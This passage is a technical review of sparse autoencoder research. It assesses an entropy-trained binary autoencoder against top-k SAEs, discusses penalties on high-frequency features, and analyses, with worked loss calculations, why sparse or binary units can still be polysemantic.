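The table compares the entropy-trained autoencoder with a top-k SAE that keeps 15 features per token. "Active" means a feature appeared in enough of the top-ten lists. GPT-4.1-mini produced the names and scores. The first four rows are for Llama 3.2-1B, and the last is for the 3-billion-parameter version.

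| Layer | Active features, top-k | Active features, entropy-trained | Mean score, top-k | Mean score, entropy-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,531 | 3,012 | 0.439 | 0.422 |
| 9 | 3,179 | 4,675 | 0.450 | 0.370 |
| 11 | 3,417 | 5,464 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| 14 | 2,702 | 6,120 | 0.389 | 0.324 |
| 20 (3B model) | 3,234 | 9,308 | 0.402 | 0.308 |

Cho and colleagues say that their autoencoder finds more active features than any other method they tested. That is true in four of the five layers, but in layer 5 the top-k SAE found 519 more. The top-k SAE also had the higher mean score in every layer and reconstructed the hidden states better.

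The number of active features depends heavily on how the procedure ranks them. In an ordinary ReLU SAE, rescaling each feature's activations to the same average and spread, without retraining, raised the count from 1,914 to 3,161 in layer 9 but lowered it from 2,065 to 744 in layer 11. Ranking by burstiness favors rare units, so it may put more distinct units on the top-ten lists than ranking by activation strength would.

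The other baselines are less informative. The paper's "gated SAE" is a ReLU with a fixed threshold of 0.5, not the design with separate gates and strengths that Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced. In layer 5, only 17 features in the paper's version counted as active, which suggests the threshold was badly matched to the data.

### Are the low-scoring features just more complex?

Cho and colleagues argue that the scores are lower because their autoencoder extracts complex features that other methods miss and that are hard to put into words. Some examples fit this explanation. One unit fires on word pieces ending in "em", in words such as "trembled" and "lemme". The language model's label for it, "tokens related to trembling or shaking actions", scored 0. The unit seems to follow a simple spelling rule, but language models are often bad at detecting letters within words.

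Other low-scoring units fire on function words that appear in similar sentences. These units might track something about the context or mix several unrelated things. The researchers also show that the hidden states that activate three high-scoring units form clear clusters, while those that activate three low-scoring units are scattered. They take this as a sign that the low-scoring units are harder to extract, but a unit that fired on random tokens would also produce scattered points.

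Their numerical argument is stronger, but the printed comparison isn't fair because it drops the worst features from only one of the autoencoders. In layer 11, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 3,500 best-scoring units of the entropy-trained autoencoder average 0.574, compared with 0.452 for all 3,417 active features of the top-k SAE. Without the features that scored 0, the top-k SAE's remaining 2,684 features average 0.575. The entropy-trained autoencoder therefore has 30% more features at about the same average score. That is a real advantage under this test, but it doesn't show that the discarded units are meaningful.

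In a separate experiment that didn't rely on names, the researchers compared the features active on film-review prompts with and without worked examples. They used the differences to build a vector that they added to the model's hidden states. Of the methods they tried, their autoencoder produced the vector that most improved the model's accuracy on prompts without worked examples. The experiment covered one dataset and one layer.

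None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the entropy penalty, because they don't include a binary autoencoder trained without it. The closest evidence comes from a compression experiment, which stores only the units whose outputs differ from their usual state. Making both penalties 100 times weaker increased the storage needed by 6% to 52%, depending on the layer. Stronger penalties therefore seem to make the code more predictable, which is what they directly reward.

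### Combining several bits into one value

Since one bit can't express degrees, Cho and colleagues also tried grouping $C$ binary outputs into a single value before decoding:

$$v=\frac{\sum_{j=0}^{C-1}2^j a_j}{2^C-1}.$$

With two bits, a feature can take the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and with four it can take 16 values. The number of combined features stayed at 8,192, so the encoder needed more binary outputs as $C$ increased. The entropy penalty applied to the individual bits, but ComSem named the combined features. The results are for layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B.

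| Bits per feature | Reconstruction loss | Active features | Features scoring above 0 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 3,882 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 2,951 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 2,170 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 2,029 | 0.376 |

The second bit reduced the reconstruction loss by 30%, and the next two together reduced it by another 10% of the original value. Cho and colleagues suggest that the number of active features fell because a single feature could now represent a graded property that had needed several one-bit features. This would fit the brightness example, where individual binary digits made little sense unless read together. But the experiment doesn't test whether the lost features were pieces of graded properties, and the small changes in mean score could be noise.

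Combining three or four bits gave fewer active features and lower scores than the top-k SAE, which had 3,417 active features and a mean score of 0.440. The paper's claim that the combined features are still better than the SAE baseline is therefore not true of those combinations when the baseline is this SAE.

### Why did the binary top-k coder get frequent features?

Some features of the binary top-k coder fired on more than half of all tokens, whereas the graphs that Cho and colleagues give for their own features show no such tail. The two binary methods differ in many ways besides the entropy penalty:

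| | Binary top-k coder | Entropy-trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Reconstruction only | Reconstruction, entropy and covariance |
| Active features per token | At most $k$, from 16 to 128 | No limit |
| Main target | Output of an MLP, with an added linear path | Hidden state of a layer |
| Language models | SmolLM2, 135M and 1.7B | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B |
| Training data | Mostly 10 billion tokens | 6.6 million hidden states, 200 passes |
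| Examples used to test names | Half active, half inactive | Active only |
| Average score | With and without weighting by firing rate | Without weighting |

The difference might come from how the researchers counted, because the paper doesn't define "activation frequency" for its graphs of binary units. If it means how often a unit outputs 1, the graphs show that the units rarely turn on. If it means how often a unit reaches the top ten by burstiness, units that often turn on would look rare, because surprising outputs rank higher. Counting how often each trained unit outputs 1 would settle this without new training.

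If the difference is real, either the penalty or the lack of a fixed limit on active units could explain it. A top-k coder uses the same small number of features for every token, so it may rely on a few broad ones. The entropy-trained autoencoder can use more units for a complicated token. The paper doesn't report how many units are on for an average token, so the autoencoder's code may be less sparse per token even if each unit is rarely on.

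A decisive experiment would train four binary autoencoders on the same hidden states, one for each combination of including or omitting the top-k rule and the entropy penalty. All four would have the same width and average number of active units, and researchers would repeat each training run. They could then compare firing rates at similar reconstruction error, and test each feature's name on examples that activate the feature and on similar-looking examples that don't.

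Simply adding the entropy penalty to a top-k coder might backfire. If exactly $k$ features fire on each token, the firing rates always sum to $k$. The entropy then reaches its minimum of 0 when the same $k$ features are on for every token and the rest are dead. Reconstruction would suffer badly, so training wouldn't go that far, but the penalty would still push towards unequal firing rates.

### Penalising frequent features directly

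The interpretability team at Google DeepMind designed a penalty with the opposite effect. Smith and colleagues point out that the usual L0 penalty depends only on the average firing rate, so it doesn't stop a few features from firing constantly. They therefore added a term that grows with the square of each feature's firing rate. We can write such a penalty as

$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right),$$

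where $p_0$ sets the rate at which the squared term begins to dominate. The table shows the slope of each penalty, meaning how much it charges for making a feature fire slightly more often. It uses $\lambda=1$ and $p_0=0.1$. The scales differ, so only the changes within a column matter.

| Firing rate | L0 penalty | With the squared term | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.02 | 9.96 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.2 | 6.63 |
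| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 3.17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 19 | −3.17 |

The squared term barely affects rare features but strongly discourages common ones. Smith and colleagues kept the ordinary L0 term because a squared penalty alone would be too weak on very rare features. For a fixed average rate, it would also push all features towards that average, removing both rare and common ones.

The researchers tested the penalty on graded JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed most of the frequently firing features and left the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. Unweighted name scores showed no clear pattern, but scores weighted by firing rate tended to improve over ordinary JumpReLU SAEs. When few features were active per token, gated SAEs still scored best. The researchers didn't test the new SAEs on practical tasks such as steering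 a model.

Google DeepMind later used a version of this idea to train SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, as described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The main penalty keeps the number of active features near a target, and a second one acts specifically on frequent features. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the second penalty "prevented the formation of high-frequency features" in all the released models. Frequent features can therefore be avoided in practice, at least in graded coders, but this doesn't show whether avoiding them is desirable.

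### Are frequent features faults?

Most kinds of SAE have some features that fire very often. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* finds that the most frequent feature in a typical ReLU, gated or JumpReLU SAE fires on at least 99% of inputs. In a typical top-k SAE it fires on about 60%, so the binary top-k coder's most frequent features aren't unusual by that standard. Very few features in a typical SAE fire this often, but in one extreme case about 10% of all features fired on more than 90% of inputs.

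The main reason to treat high-frequency features as faults is that they are hard to interpret. The same problem appears outside language models. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts protein structures and reports that almost no feature in a high-frequency band had a clear interpretation, so its main sweep concentrates on rarer features.

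Sun and colleagues object to penalties like Google DeepMind's because many frequent features reflect information that the language model uses. Position in a sentence, for instance, is relevant to almost every prediction. Training their SAEs for longer also didn't reduce the number of frequent features, which suggests that these features aren't just a sign of unfinished training.

Some of these features would be nearly impossible to name from examples, because the tokens that activate them show no obvious pattern. Sun and colleagues found a group of such features in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. Compared with other features, their encoder weights overlap more with directions that have little direct effect on which word the model predicts. Removing one pair of them changed the model's confidence in its predictions, and the pair's combined activation closely tracked that confidence. About 40%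 of the frequent features in that layer belong to this group, although some features in the group had little effect when removed.

Still, Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the frequent features they studied. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Others may together span the right directions without individually matching quantities the model uses. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, supports this second explanation. SAEs trained from different random starting weights learned frequent features that spanned roughly the same space, but the individual features differed. The information seems to come from the language model, while the way an SAE divides it into features is partly arbitrary.

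In the comments on the post by Smith and colleagues, one reader argued that frequent features might be axes of a space that the model uses all the time. If so, using the frequency penalty to split them into rarer features could improve the name scores while making the SAE a worse description of the model. The researchers agreed that this was plausible. One of them replied that an improvised training method is acceptable if the evaluation measures what people care about, but the reader doubted that name scores do.

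To test this, researchers could train SAEs with and without the penalty on the same model and look in both for quantities known to be always relevant, such as sentence position and the model's confidence. If the penalised SAE still represents these quantities accurately with a few rare, nameable features, the frequent features were probably unnecessary. If it loses the quantities or spreads them across many obscure features, the penalty has mostly made the firing rates look better.

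## Can a unit be sparse and binary and still mean several things?

A penalty can make a unit fire rarely, and a step function can restrict it to 0 or 1, but neither determines which inputs switch it on. A unit that fires on 1% of tokens could detect one concept that occurs on 1% of tokens, or ten unrelated concepts that each occur on 0.1%. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues argued that the way language models learn to predict text favours units with several meanings, and that no change of architecture can fully prevent this.

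### Models with one active neuron at a time

Before they settled on sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to build language models whose own neurons were monosemantic. They expected these models to predict text badly, but thought they would still be valuable for research. In the most extreme version, only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. The paper describes these experiments in a few sentences and gives no figures, so the case rests mainly on the reasoning:

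1. Superposition relies on combinations of active neurons. If only one neuron can be active, there are no combinations, so there is no superposition.
2. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next.
3. A neuron that fires on several features, without distinguishing them, can reduce this loss more than a neuron that identifies one feature and ignores the others.
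4. Training can therefore produce polysemantic neurons even when superposition is impossible.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition more strictly. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still read each of them back. The three colours that shared two neurons met both conditions. If the only active neuron in a layer fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests, the second condition fails, because nothing in that layer shows which one is present.

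### Four features and one binary neuron

Bricken and colleagues illustrate the argument with four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, all are equally likely, and each is followed by its own token. The model must predict the token from a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. When the neuron's state leaves $n$ equally likely tokens, the model's cross-entropy loss is $\ln n$.

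If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token exactly a quarter of the time, and three tokens remain possible otherwise, so the average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on A or B, two tokens always remain possible, so the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The second neuron gives better predictions even though it never identifies which feature is present.

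We can take this calculation further than Bricken and colleagues do. Without the neuron, the loss would be $\ln 4$, the entropy of the four features. The feature that is present determines whether the neuron fires, so seeing the neuron's output removes an amount of uncertainty exactly equal to the entropy of that output:

$$\text{loss}=\ln 4-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Here $p$ is the neuron's firing rate. The loss depends on how often the neuron fires, not on which features make it fire. $H(p)$ peaks at $p=1/2$, which is why firing for two features gives a better loss than firing for one.

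### What a sparsity penalty changes

Now suppose that training adds a penalty of $c$ times the firing rate. The total is lowest when

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{c}}.$$

A larger $c$ therefore makes the neuron fire less often. With four equally likely features, the firing rate can only be a multiple of 1/4, and the best choice changes with $c$ as follows. Bold marks the lowest total in each column.

| Neuron fires on | Firing rate | Loss alone | With $c=0.25$ | With $c=1$ | With $c=3$ |
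|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | **1.39** |
| A | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | **1.07** | 1.57 |
| A or B | 0.50 | **0.69** | **0.82** | 1.19 | 2.19 |
| A, B or C | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 1.57 | 3.07 |

Firing on a single feature is best when $c$ is between about 0.52 and 2.25. A suitable penalty therefore makes this neuron monosemantic, but only because no combination of features has a total probability of 1/4.

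Suppose instead that one feature has a probability of 1/4 and six others have a probability of 1/8 each. With $c=\ln 3$, or about 1.10, the best firing rate is again 1/4. The neuron can reach it by firing on the common feature or on any of the 15 pairs of rarer ones. Firing on just one of the rarer features is worse. All 16 options have the same loss and penalty, so the penalty affects how often the neuron fires but doesn't determine whether it fires on one feature or two.

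The same is true of any penalty that depends only on the firing rate, including one that holds the rate near a target or lowers the entropy of a unit's average output. A saturation penalty has no effect, because this neuron is already binary.

Cross-entropy favours grouping features that have similar consequences, which could make units more coherent. The example leaves this out because its four features all lead to different tokens, so every pairing is equally good. If A and B were followed by the same token, a neuron firing on A or B would have a loss of 0.35, compared with 0.69 for one firing on A or C. A neuron whose inputs look unrelated may still have a consistent effect on the next token, as with the feature that promotes female pronouns.

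### From one neuron to a whole layer

The preference for several meanings is much stronger when a layer has too few neurons for its features. For example, a layer might have 100 binary neurons, of which at most one can fire, and inputs that each contain one of 1,000 equally likely features. If each neuron fires on ten features, the loss is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. If each neuron fires on a different feature and the other 900 features leave every neuron off, the loss is $0.9\ln 900$, or 6.12. In the layer with the lower loss, every neuron is binary and fires on only 1% of inputs, but has ten meanings.

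With 1,000 neurons, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero, so the argument depends on having too few neurons for that. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model of children's stories may have had enough neurons, or nearly enough, which could help explain why its neurons seemed easy to interpret.

In the toy example, the neuron is also the only source of information about the input. A transformer passes each layer's input around the MLP as well as through it, so later layers can still use a feature that no neuron in this layer detects. This should weaken the pressure on each neuron to cover as many features as possible, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

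If several binary neurons can fire at once, they can share features without ambiguity. Suppose one neuron fires on A or B and another fires on A or C. The four features A, B, C and D then produce four different on/off patterns, so the loss is zero, although each neuron has two meanings. If one neuron fired only on A and the other only on B, both would be off for C and for D, and the loss would be 0.35. As with the binary digits that encoded brightness, we can interpret each neuron only together with the other.

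### Does squared error avoid the problem?

Bricken and colleagues limit their argument to cross-entropy. With squared error, they say, monosemantic units may do as well as polysemantic ones, or even better. We can check this by making the target a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The table compares the losses for the two sets of features used above, without a sparsity penalty.

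| Features | Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely | One feature | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Four equally likely | Two features | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| One common, six rarer | The common feature | 1.34 | 0.63 |
| One common, six rarer | Two rarer features | 1.34 | 0.71 |

In the first case, giving a unit two meanings instead of one lowers cross-entropy and leaves squared error unchanged. In the second, it leaves cross-entropy unchanged and raises squared error.

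Bricken and colleagues say their argument does not apply to sparse autoencoders, because these learn by reducing squared error. However, the examples they give involve features that never occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that an autoencoder with too few units can also gain from mixing concepts that often occur together.

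Suppose the concepts "dog", "leash" and "car" are each either present or absent, and their directions are perpendicular to one another. An autoencoder with only two units could have one for dogs and one for cars, and leave out leashes. It could instead keep the car unit and replace the dog unit with one that adds both the dog and leash directions. This mixed unit is right when a dog and a leash appear together and wrong when a dog appears alone, so it gives a lower error than the dog unit if dogs appear with leashes more often than without them.

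Concepts can occur together often without being correlated. If dogs and leashes each appear in 70% of photographs, independently of each other, then 70% of the photographs with a dog also contain a leash. When concepts never occur together, this reason for mixing disappears, which fits the exemption.

A related theorem covers an autoencoder that has the lowest error possible for its number of active units and can reach that error only by mixing concepts. Making it more monosemantic requires either more active units or a larger error. The general theorem is almost true by definition, because adding a requirement can never improve the best available solution. The calculations for specific cases are more informative, but they rely on strong simplifying assumptions, including that concepts are perpendicular and that units combine them only in all-or-nothing proportions.

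Mencattini and colleagues also use the theorem to question automated naming. They compared pairs of published top-k SAEs in which one had lower error with no more active units than the other, or fewer active units with no higher error. By their reasoning, that SAE should be more polysemantic, but the name scores rated it less polysemantic in 89% of the pairs. This is weak evidence against the scores, because the theorem describes the best possible SAEs, and a well-trained SAE can be better than a badly trained one in every respect.

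### Making toy networks monosemantic

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) made small networks highly monosemantic using squared error, a year before the argument about cross-entropy appeared. Jermyn also co-wrote the 2023 paper.

In one experiment, a fixed random projection compressed 512 artificial features, each present on one input in 64, into 64 numbers. A network with 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover the original features. A neuron counted as monosemantic if, when the features were presented one at a time at full strength, a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

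Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two. Networks could therefore have monosemantic neurons without a higher loss in this task, but ordinary training didn't reliably produce them.

These neurons tended to have negative biases, which keep a neuron off when other features interfere faintly. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. This turned all the neurons off and left them without a gradient, so the researchers let the biases drift slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate. An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well, as long as it was neither too weak nor too strong.

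Networks that started with negative biases did slightly worse than more polysemantic ones when there were 256 to 512 neurons for the 512 features, but better when there were more than 512. This fits the idea that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons.

Wide layers require a lot of computation, so Jermyn and colleagues tried removing connections at random before training. Even a modest reduction raised the loss so much that a fully connected layer did better for the same amount of computation. This result is about sparse connections rather than sparse activations. In Gao and colleagues' later weight-sparse models, the connections to keep were selected during training.

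Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of neurons that each fired on most features. The group had 33 neurons when the input had 32 numbers, 65 when it had 64, and about 130 when it had 128. No neuron in the group has a simple name, but together they have a simple function, which is to slightly raise the network's estimate of each feature in proportion to that feature's apparent strength. This helps when a faint feature is hard to distinguish from interference.

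With this method, monosemantic neurons gradually disappeared as features became more common, and almost none remained once an average input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions. The neurons were graded, so binary ones might behave differently. The experiment also doesn't establish whether monosemanticity reduces performance in larger networks. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls that question unsettled and cites one study in which performance improved as monosemanticity fell and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity.

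### Sharing a neuron by accident

Two features can also end up on the same neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Incidental polysemanticity* shows this in an autoencoder that receives one feature at a time and has an L1 penalty on its hidden activations. The random starting weights connect each feature to one neuron slightly more strongly than to the others. Training increases this difference until only that neuron represents the feature.

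With $m$ neurons, any two features have a $1/m$ chance of starting with the same leading neuron. If they push it in the same direction, they interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If one makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, a ReLU at the output can separate them, so the neuron keeps representing both. For $n$ features, this gives about $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and still four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range roughly matched the formula.

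A hidden unit that outputs only 0 or 1 has no negative state, so two features can't share it by using opposite signs. Binary outputs therefore remove one cause of polysemanticity. But according to the post, sharing can be harmless for other reasons, such as the two features never occurring in the same context. Later layers could then use other units to determine whether a firing means Korean text or an HTTP request.

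### Why sigmoid and tanh gave opposite results

Bounded activation functions seem to strongly affect superposition in one toy comparison. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* studies networks that compress ten features into five numbers and then rebuild them. With a sigmoid, all five numbers mixed features once features were sometimes absent. With tanh, the S-shaped curve from HashNet, there was almost no superposition. The network represented the most important features separately and left out the rest, much as a linear network would.

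These results provide little evidence about saturating hidden units, because the hidden layer in this experiment is linear. The activation function acts only on the output, where the correct values lie between 0 and 1. A sigmoid can remove interference from absent features, as ReLU does, because its lower flat part is at 0. The lower flat part of tanh is at −1, which is never a correct value, and the researchers point out that the negative half of its range is useless for this task.

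In the three-colour example, ReLU removes the two products of −1/2 that appear when only red is present. Tanh would turn them into −0.46, leaving most of the interference in place.

The two S-shaped curves are otherwise the same, because

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)=\frac{1+\tanh(z/2)}{2}.$$

The contrast therefore probably comes from where the flat parts lie relative to the correct outputs, not from the shape of the curve. *Controlling Superposition* offers some support. It gradually raises ReLU's slope on the negative side from 0 to 1, which turns the function into a straight line, and superposition declines as the slope rises.

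The size of the sigmoid effect is also doubtful. In a larger version with 200 features and 20 dimensions, the sigmoid network appeared to represent nearly 20 features per dimension, although only ten per dimension existed. The measure may count large weights as extra features, and a sigmoid needs large weights to produce outputs near 0 and 1.

### Bounded neurons in classifiers

*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compares tanh and ReLU hidden neurons in small networks trained to sort four random clusters of inputs into two classes, with two clusters in each. Tanh neurons came to respond alike to both clusters in a class, while many ReLU neurons specialised in one cluster.

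The difference comes from where each activation function is flat. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that already activate it, so training strengthens the responses it started with. A tanh neuron learns most from inputs that haven't pushed it to either extreme. If it responds strongly to one of two clusters in a class, training mainly increases its response to the other.

The two clusters in a class share only their label. Someone looking only at the inputs might call the tanh neuron polysemantic, while someone who knew the task could name it after the class.

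Having many more neurons than classes doesn't guarantee that each neuron responds to only one class. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) analyses wide networks trained with squared error to assign random labels to unrelated inputs. In a network with 500 sigmoid neurons and three classes, some groups of neurons responded to one class and others to two. With ReLU, only a few neurons responded to the classes.

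A neuron that is on for two of three classes is off only for the third. The next layer can use either state equally well, so "not class three" may be a good name for the neuron. With four classes, a neuron that is on for two and off for two has no such simple description unless the classes in one of the pairs have something in common.
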